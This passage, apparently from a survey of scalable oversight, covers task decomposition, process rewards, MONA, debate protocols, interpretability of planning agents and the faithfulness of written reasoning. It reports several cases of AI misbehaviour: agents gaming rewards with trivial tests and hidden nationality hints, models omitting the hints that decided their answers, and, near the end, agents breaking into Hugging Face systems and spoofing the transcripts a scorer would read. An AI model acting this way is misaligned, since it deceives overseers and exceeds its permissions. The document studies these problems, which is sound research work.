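AlphaZero and iterated amplification differ in the last two rows. Every game of Go has a winner, however badly the players play, so AlphaZero always has an outside standard to learn from. Iterated amplification has only the person's judgment, which the person can't exercise without understanding the subquestions. In AlphaZero's search, a branch is useful if it leads to better moves, even if no one can explain why.

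Christiano does not propose using AlphaZero's search for oversight. He writes that using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, meaning that a policy that started with the right aims could lose them as it improved. AlphaZero is good evidence that repeated improvement and imitation can produce superhuman play, but it isn't evidence that the same loop would get that far if a person had to understand every improvement.

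### Summarising a book from its parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a fixed version of this approach on whole novels. A program cut each book into passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at each stage, without reading the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

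"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on 40 popular books from 2020 that they had not seen. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any single stage, because errors at each stage carried over into the next.

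Splitting the text caused some of the problems. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up resentment through details that are each too minor for a chapter summary. The book summary could then miss a main theme even if every chapter summary was reasonable.

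### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to supervise steps. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps, for example by the share that are correct. A solution with four correct steps out of five and a wrong answer would get an outcome reward of 0 and a process reward of 0.8.

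In early work on maths problems, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding correct answers was enough to keep wrong answers rare, but that sound reasoning also required feedback on the steps. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected AI responses to 2,500 science, maths and engineering problems. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation.

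Wang and colleagues then trained a model by rewarding right answers only when the derivation was also sound. Compared with rewarding every right answer, this raised the model's scores on three sets of competition maths problems by 8.29, 9.12 and 7.31 percentage points. However, another AI model checked the derivations, and the problems all had known answers.

Rewarding individual steps can also make the whole solution worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small language model on school maths problems, rewarding it for calculations that matched a reference solution. It got 63.73% of test problems right, compared with 53.75% for a model rewarded only for answers. But in a sample of 45 questions, only 10 of its solutions were logically sound as a whole, compared with 18 for the answer-only model and 27 for a model whose reward was based 90% on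 steps and 10% on answers. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since rewarding each correct calculation does little to train a model to make them fit together.

The broadest comparison is *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, in which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained AI verifiers to pick the best of several solutions. Verifiers that scored each step did better in maths, but lost that advantage across 14 subjects. The most reliable verifier across those subjects read the entire solution, wrote an assessment and gave a single verdict. This is evidence against grading the reasoning one step at a time, but not for ignoring it.

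Lee and colleagues show that step-by-step verdicts become less reliable as solutions get longer. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and rejects a solution if any step fails, would accept 82% of perfect 10-step solutions but only 36% of perfect 50-step ones. Verifiers that stop at the first mistake also reject solutions that later correct it. Outside maths, the training labels for steps came from another AI model and were often wrong.

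AI agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, are even harder to grade this way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent may fail because it left out an action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

### Good steps that add up to a bad plan

Even if an overseer could score every step, an agent trained on the total score might learn steps that look fine separately but do harm together. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this problem in a programming task. A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could pass.

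Their remedy changes what the agent has a reason to plan for. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest

reward for a + expected rewards for everything that follows

MONA replaces the second part with the overseer's opinion:

reward for a + overseer's estimate of how useful a will be later

An agent trained this way can still pursue long plans, but only if each step looks promising to the overseer. It gains nothing from writing trivial tests now to make the code easier to write later. In the experiment, the MONA agent got a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

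The overseer's estimate must not depend on what actually happens next. In another task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them using only the summaries. When the estimate came from running a fixed copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that detects the test cases and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

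### A million steps without an error

A system that works in many small steps also has many chances to make a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting can solve this problem when the steps are simple enough. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six discs.

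Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task for a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position, and both became input for the next call.

They repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

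pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose one call in 1,000 is wrong, which is roughly the error rate they found for short responses.

| Lead required | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 35% |
| 3 votes | about 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Voting is much less useful if a particular position confuses the model every time, and it lowers accuracy if the same wrong answer is more common than the right one. The researchers therefore discarded responses that were very long or badly formatted, which were often signs of confusion. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all the moves without an error.

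This is strong evidence that small steps can make execution reliable, but not that a system can find the steps itself, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, since an agent with the strategy needs to know only the current position and the last move. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results from agents that choose their own subtasks when multiplying large numbers, but they leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way.

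### What the steps may cost

The main objection to all these methods is that a system forced to work in human-sized steps may perform worse than one that isn't. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer approving moves one at a time would probably have rejected it, so MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

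A stronger version of the objection is that some skills can't be broken into steps at all. A good judgment may depend on weighing hundreds of faint clues together, none of which would be worth reporting as the answer to a subquestion. Recognizing resentment that builds slowly through a novel is a simple example.

Supporters can reply that some loss is worth accepting when the reward only approximates what people want. A brilliant strategy and a way of cheating can then both look incomprehensible, and refusing both may be sensible. In the programming task, for example, the agent with the lower measured reward was the better programmer. In Go, by contrast, the reward is exactly right, so giving up Move 37 is a pure loss.

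They can also reply that a step has to be checkable, even if a person wouldn't naturally work that way. For instance, an overseer might approve a surprising step after reading an explanation. Iterated amplification also doesn't require splitting the work efficiently. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to imitate.

The evidence on the size of the loss is thin:

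| Experiment | Effect of working in steps or checking them |
|---|---|
| Iterated amplification on toy tasks | At worst modestly slower learning, and about twice the computation per question |
| Book summaries | Much worse than people, with no comparison to a model that read the whole book |
| Checking derivations in competition maths | A gain of 7 to 9 percentage points |
| MONA on programming | Lower measured reward, better programs |
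| Tower of Hanoi | No errors, at a cost of at least three calls per move |

In these experiments, imposing steps did not always reduce performance much. But most of the tasks had a known answer or a known way to split them, and none of the experiments measured the loss where it should be greatest, in a system like AlphaZero that is already stronger than its overseers. Researchers could train a Go program only on moves that a weaker player approves in advance, then measure how the program's strength depends on the approver's. Flat search gains less from subgoals as its value function improves, so the performance lost by imposing them may well grow with capability.

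The size of the loss also affects whether anyone will use these methods. *Search versus design* warns that large economic rewards will tempt developers to deploy effective systems they don't understand. It concludes that building systems out of parts people can understand has to become competitive with ordinary training. Debate and similar methods are meant to avoid the loss by letting the system work in its own way and asking it afterwards for an argument that a person can check.

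### Understanding every part

Even if imposed steps had no drawbacks, researchers would still disagree about whether a person who understands every step understands the system. *Search versus design* argues that people already establish trust in systems by understanding their parts. When regulators approve a new aircraft, they rely on descriptions of how each subsystem works as well as on test flights. A good description lets an engineer use a part without remembering everything inside it, and anyone who doubts the description can open the part up and check.

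Critics point out that understanding the parts of a system doesn't automatically mean understanding the whole. An engineer can understand every transistor in a computer, and how they connect, without knowing what a neural network running on it has learned. Someone who checked every logic gate while a malicious program ran would find each gate working correctly.

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the strategy in the prompts works only for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, every worker could follow it perfectly and every reviewer could approve each move, yet the tower would end up on the wrong peg. The reviewers would miss the mistake because it is in the strategy, and they are asked to check only single moves.

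The aircraft is different because somebody also understands how the subsystems work together. Iterated amplification tries to provide that understanding by having a person combine the answers at every level. But each person sees only one question and the answers to its subquestions, so in a large enough tree of questions, nobody may understand the overall plan. Supporters accept that a system built from trustworthy parts may still be untrustworthy. They hope to start with assistants that have no harmful aims and combine them only in ways that don't create any. Critics doubt that this is possible if the group can design something that no member understands, because a member who can't follow the design can't tell what it is for.

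## Letting the system work its own way and asking it for a checkable argument

Debate and related methods let a system reach an answer by any route, including flat search, as long as it can then defend the answer in parts that a person can judge.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. One AI system gives an answer and defends it, while another tries to show that the answer is wrong. A human judge decides who won, and developers use the verdict to train both systems. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

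### One chess claim, argued to the end

In *recursive debate*, the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough for the judge to check. Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win by giving up the queen. The judge is a beginner who knows the rules and can recognise checkmate.

1. Black has three legal replies to the sacrifice. Alice splits her claim into three subclaims, one for each reply, saying that White still wins.
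2. Bob picks the subclaim he thinks is false, say the one where Black's king captures the queen.
3. Alice names White's next move and claims that White wins after each of Black's replies to that move. Bob picks again.
4. They continue until the board shows checkmate or White has too few pieces left to win. The judge looks at that position and gives the verdict.

With five rounds and three possible replies in each, the full argument has 243 final positions, but the judge looks at only one. If the sacrifice works, Alice can reach checkmate whatever Bob picks. If it fails, Bob can keep Alice defending a false claim by picking a refuting reply in every round.

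This debate is just a game of chess, so a program like AlphaZero could take part unchanged. Alice can use her value function to choose every move and never has to explain the sacrifice. The judge may get good evidence that the sacrifice wins without understanding why.

Outside games, the debaters split a claim into reasons. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a dispute over a large piece of code. Bob says one function returns a wrong value, Alice traces through the function, and Bob challenges a single step. They end up disagreeing about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

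The original theory of debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge who can check only easy problems could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

### A flaw that nobody can find

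Real debaters have limited computing power, so Bob may know that Alice's claim is false without knowing where her argument goes wrong. An *obfuscated argument* has so many parts that nobody can efficiently find its flaw.

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments. Her example uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

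Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of the ten subclaims is false. He would have to factor the number to find out which, so he can only guess. Alice then splits the range he picks into ten smaller ranges, which she can do without knowing where the flaw is. Bob will guess right five times in a row in only one debate out of 100,000.

A learned value function could leave Bob with the same problem. It might correctly give White a low score, based on patterns from millions of games, without identifying the reply that refutes the sacrifice. Bob can score the position after each reply and pick the reply that scores worst for White, but this works only if those scores are accurate too. Alice has an incentive to steer the debate towards positions where the scores are inaccurate.

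### Twenty subclaims at 95%

If nobody can settle the subclaims, the judge might try giving each one a probability. Suppose an argument holds only if 20 independent subclaims are all true. If each is 95% likely, the argument has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of holding, and the judge should reject it. If each is 97% likely, the chance is 54%, and the judge should accept it. An error of two percentage points on every subclaim therefore reverses the verdict. Few judges could tell 95% from 97%, and measuring the difference would take a track record of roughly 500 similar claims.

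The argument's chance of holding also depends on how the subclaims are related. If the 20 subclaims are either all true or all false, the argument is 95% likely to hold. If exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one, each is still 95% likely to be true, but the argument certainly fails.

### An opponent who only has to be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a version that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits the claim. Bob, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Alice then picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high. Her reward for the round is

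weight × direction × (outcome − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and the direction is +1 if Alice says "too low" and −1 if she says "too high". The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, it is the human judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, it comes from Bob's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so Alice can gain if his estimates contradict each other. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight grows from round to round, so the human verdict counts most.

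In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim then has a probability of 90% and the whole claim has a probability of zero, which agrees with the quick test. If Alice says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is.

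Bob could use the same tactic against a true argument by spreading a little doubt over many subclaims. The method therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, however those changes are related.

An argument that needs all 20 of its subclaims has a ρ of 20, because a 5% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims most of 90 studies found a drug effective, and says that 60 did. At least 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

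The paper proves that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims. It also proves that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who stops her from gaining on average from wrong answers, even if her argument is unstable. Unstable arguments therefore make the method less useful but not less safe, since the true ones lose along with the false ones.

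The second result is weaker than it sounds. The proof constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. It also lets Bob's computation grow as 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. For 20 subclaims, that factor is about 10¹⁸, so in practice Alice would have to split each claim into only a few parts at a time.

### Checking a random part

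*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one. The human judge checks only the final claim.

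Bob doesn't need any idea which subclaim is false. If Alice is wrong about the majority of drug studies, she must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60 she relies on, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. With d levels of splitting, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows this for three levels.

| What Alice's argument needs at each level | ρ | Chance that one debate exposes a false claim | Endings in the full argument |
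|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 subclaims | 20 | at least 1 in 8,000 | 8,000 |
| A majority of 90, with 60 said to be true | 4 | at least 1 in 64 | 729,000 |

About 290 debates would expose the false majority claim with 99% probability. For the other argument, random checks are no better than reading everything.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, so better debate rules alone won't solve the problem of fragile arguments.

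The argument for the queen sacrifice is fragile because White has to win after every reply, so with 30 legal replies, ρ is 30. The original form of debate can still handle this argument if Bob plays well enough to find the refutation, but random checks are a poor substitute for that skill.

### Doing without an opponent

Debate needs two systems of similar ability, and one of them has to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider these assumptions potentially unrealistic and use a single prover. The task is a long computation that includes many questions to people, such as whether each passage of a contract is acceptable. One of their protocols works like this:

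1. The prover carries out the whole computation and sends the overseer a short digital fingerprint of all the questions and answers, so that it can't change them later.
2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed result from those answers.
3. The overseer picks some of the answers at random and puts the same questions to people.

The computation must be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The overseer checks 2/ε answers chosen at random. If ε is 5%, the overseer checks 40 answers, whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a million. If more than 5% of the answers were wrong, 40 checks would miss every wrong answer at most 13% of the time, and the overseer could repeat the procedure to reduce that risk.

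A contract that one bad clause can ruin is not robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Repeating questions this way wouldn't be enough for a contract with 1,000 clauses, because the answers about any one clause would still be only a thousandth of the total.

### When nobody can describe the computation

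In Chen and colleagues' paper, the overseer has a description of the computation the overseer wants done and lacks only the power to do it. The paper leaves open the case where the overseer has no description, for example because nobody knows how to perform the task. This may be the usual case for a system that relies on a learned value function.

The network itself has an exact description. A prover could use it to show that AlphaZero's value function gives a position a score of 0.8, but that would show only that the network ran correctly, not that White is winning. The overseer needs a description of a computation that gives the right answer. In chess, the rules provide one, since in principle a program could search every line to the end. No such procedure exists for deciding whether a transit plan is good for a city, and a network that has learned to score transit plans does not provide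 one.

Debate relaxes this requirement. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the overseer needs only a simple rule for combining subclaims. Alice works out how to split the main claim as the debate proceeds, but she must be able to find a suitable split. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that both debaters may know the right answer but have only unstable arguments for it. Similarly, a system whose answer comes from a learned value function might have only an unstable argument for it, or none at all.

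Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that AI systems will probably surpass people less through raw computing power than through what they have learned about the world, and they centre their theory on learning. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters know which arguments the judge will accept. In their model, the debaters have to learn this over a series of questions. The debaters see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the true answer, and the theory counts how many questions they get wrong.

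Opposition between debaters can hinder this learning. In one example, debaters who each minimise their own avoidable losses can give wrong answers in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a practical cooperative method in which the systems reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

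Learning through debate is also very sensitive to bad verdicts. If the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, the number of mistakes stays close to k when k is large.

This theory suits systems with learned knowledge better, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because it assumes that for every question, some way of arguing would lead the judge to the right answer. A learned value function can be accurate without anyone having such an argument.

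### Parts that still need judgement

The protocols with guarantees also assume that the human judges the final small claim correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that for some tasks the human often won't. They consider a safety assessment that combines many pieces of research to estimate whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new agent. Experts can disagree about this even when the question is narrow.

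Errors in different parts are also likely to be correlated. AIs doing the research may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and papers share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that the agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the papers all rest on one doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as one in ten.

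*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this kind of correlation among copies of an AI model judging the same item. On one benchmark, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for small Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models. At 0.95, nine judges provide little more information than one. Errors on different subclaims may be less correlated than repeated verdicts on the same item.

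Bowkis and colleagues also give the main reply to their argument, which is that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research. The reply is persuasive about the parts, but somebody also has to combine them. If the conclusion depends on every subclaim, small errors in the parts can reverse the verdict, as in the example with 20 subclaims. A judge might then do better by considering the whole question directly. Decomposition therefore helps only if the parts are easier to judge by enough to make up for the accumulated errors.

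Stability offers some protection, because its definition allows for correlated errors. If each drug study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. But this limit quadruples with each further level of splitting, so with three levels it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to a question about a little-known scientific or technological development. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

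Carro and colleagues tested judges on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This corrected some misconceptions, but 57.6% is still far from reliable. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which could be the wrong one, did not help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

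Results with AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, but that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if the judges' errors are highly correlated.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's average F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

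The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. This pattern is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect.

Neither study tested the recursive splitting that the theory depends on. They are evidence that hearing an objection can help a judge, but not that a judge can safely decide a huge argument by looking at one small part. Chess would be a good place to test this, by having strong programs debate claims about positions in front of weak players and measuring how the players' accuracy changes as the refutations get harder to find.

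Debate may also be useful in training. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training makes models less likely to earn reward by exploiting flaws in the feedback, compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a study in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

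## What reading a system's internals can and cannot tell an overseer

Debate can give an overseer reason to believe an answer, but not to trust the aims of the system that produced it. The two Sokoban programs make the same pushes, but one aims for the targets and the other for the right-hand side. Both could win a debate about whether their pushes solve the level. The programs differ only inside their networks until someone tests them on a level with targets on the left.

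### Four tests for internal evidence

An overseer who hopes to find that difference needs four things from internal evidence:

1. *Discovery*: the method finds concepts that nobody thought to look for.
2. *Coverage*: it gives an estimate of how much of the network's computation remains unexplained.
3. *Prediction*: the explanation predicts what the system will do in situations unlike those used to find it.
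4. *Use*: an intervention shows that the system's behaviour depends on the part in question.

A probe for "this box is on a target" would probably succeed on both programs, because the targets in every training level are also the squares furthest to the right. To identify the second program, the overseer would have to think of probing for distance from the right-hand wall, or have a method that finds that concept without being told to look for it. An intervention might show that a program uses its target feature, but the program could also be using a second feature in the part of it that nobody has explained.

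An explanation can account for nearly all of a system's choices and still miss a harmful aim. If it reproduces the system's choices in 99.9% of ordinary situations, an aim that affects one choice in 10,000 could do so only in the remaining 0.1%.

The studies of game-playing networks do best on use and worst on coverage. The grades below are rough.

| Study | Discovery | Coverage | Prediction | Use |
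|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues, AlphaZero | Partly: found unlabelled patterns, most still unexplained | No | No | No |
| Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero | Yes, for one simple kind of concept | No | Partly: grandmasters matched more moves | Partly: steering worked for familiar themes |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | No | No | Partly: plans predicted moves on new levels | Yes |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | Partly: sorted the channels by hand | Partly: 21 of 96 channels unlabelled | Yes, including on larger boards | Yes |
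| Jenner and colleagues, Leela | No | No | No | Yes, in puzzles the network solves |
| Lin and colleagues, Leela | Yes | Partly: measured the replacement's errors | No | Yes |
| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela | No | No | Partly: steering worked on unseen puzzles | Yes |

Only Taufeeque and colleagues' study at least partly passes every test, and it concerns a small network whose channels are laid out like the board. Even clearly passing the test for use doesn't show that a system will act on the information it uses, since Leela can find a winning move, use it in its computation and still play another.

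### Predicting an agent's next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's internals help in predicting its behaviour. They trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban:

- MuZero, which searches inside a learned model.
- Thinker, which has a learned model and also learns how to plan with it.
- DRC, the recurrent network that forms plans without a separate search.
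- IMPALA, which has no learned model and shows no sign of planning.

They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to output each agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

The predictor was right 40% of the time when given only the board and MuZero's current action, and 87% of the time when also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. If errors at each step were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

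For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor received activations instead of an explicit plan, and its accuracy improved only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the activations contained a plan or just described the board in a more convenient form. The result may also understate how much a well-trained DRC's activations would help the predictor. Chung and colleagues trained their DRC for 25 million steps, while Guez and colleagues trained the original for a billion. Even a well-trained DRC makes mistakes in its early plans, though Bush and colleagues found that it almost always fixed them later.

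In a second test, the researchers painted a random floor square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had the predictor forecast whether the player would stand on it within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help the predictor at all, probably because the colour, like the vase in the delivery robot's corridor, doesn't affect the reward.

The plans of MuZero and Thinker did help with the blue square, but partly because the researchers had trained the agents' models to reproduce the whole picture of the board, which MuZero's usual training does not require. This extra training makes this kind of system easier to oversee, and it did not reduce the agents' performance.

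An overseer can also predict a system's behaviour by simulating it instead of reading its internals. Chung and colleagues trained a separate model of the environment and ran DRC and IMPALA inside it. When the model was accurate, this predicted their behaviour better than plans predicted the behaviour of MuZero and Thinker. They then made accurate modelling difficult by shrinking the model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or showing the player up to one step from its true position. Action predictions based on simulation generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans, but the results for the blue square were mixed.

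Internal plans are therefore most useful when nobody can simulate the environment well, as is usual for a system acting in the real world. But the predictor learned from up to 50,000 recorded steps and was tested on new levels of the same kind, so the experiment is only a weak version of the prediction test. The predictor also gives the overseer a forecast without a reason for it.

### Planning in language models

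A language model writes one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming line without representing the last word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 test of this by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line of a couplet was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of the second line.

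The model normally ended its line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The early features therefore influenced which line the model wrote, which is good evidence that it planned a rhyme before starting the line.

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition of planning that researchers could apply to any model and task. Under their definition, a model is planning for a later token if one of its features meets two criteria:

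- *Future-token encoding*: the feature promotes a particular token that appears only later in the text. Researchers check this by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction.
- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later token from the text.

To suppress a feature, they change the activations e at an early position:

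e ← e − α·w

Here w is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. They call it *improvisation* if a feature promotes the later token but affects the text only immediately before that token appears.

Testing every feature at every position would take too long, so the researchers first found a small set of features, typically 20,000 to 30,000 across all positions, that accounted for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token. They tested only those features, in groups.

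Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Some features responded to the sounds it had to rhyme and others to the idea of compulsion, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word. Two models can produce acceptable rhymes in different ways, so an overseer can't assume that an explanation of one applies to the other.

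The researchers also tested Gemma on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature promoting "1" was active as soon as the model wrote "sorted", several tokens before "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

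The version of Gemma without instruction training solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it planned for both the right token and a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the features for the minus sign gave the right formula. An overseer would want to make such corrections more generally, but the researchers already knew the right answer.

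This study uses "planning" in a weak sense. In two of the three main examples, the earliest feature was in the network's first layer, where little computation has happened yet. The feature may reflect a learned association between "sorted" and a later "1" rather than a decision about how to solve the problem. The method could also miss a plan that isn't tied to a particular word, such as a plan to mislead the reader. It needs the finished text to identify which later tokens to look for, so it can't yet warn an overseer in advance, though Nainani and colleagues think a live version is possible.

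### Does written reasoning match the computation?

The reasoning language models write before they answer often looks like human decomposition, with a problem split into parts, a result for each part and a conclusion. It may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, but an overseer may be inclined to treat it as one because reading it requires no probes.

Training on final answers rewards any written reasoning that helps the model answer correctly, whether or not it accurately describes the model's computation. Some of the computation behind each token also never appears in the text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" as a rhyme before writing a line of a poem, but did not write that down first.

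A model's written reasoning should match its computation more closely when the model needs the text to solve the problem. A network can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass. The Leela network, for example, seems to look no further ahead than about the seventh move. For a longer calculation, a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back, so its answer may depend on them. If it could have found the answer in a single pass, the written steps may be a justification for an answer it already had.

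In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions to test whether reasoning models' written reasoning reflected how they chose their answers. When the models used a hint to choose an answer, they mentioned it less than half the time. When they left it out, a reader would have seen plausible steps towards the answer without learning that the hint had decided it.

A system may also tamper with the record. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents looked for ways to edit their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found successful small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts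 it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

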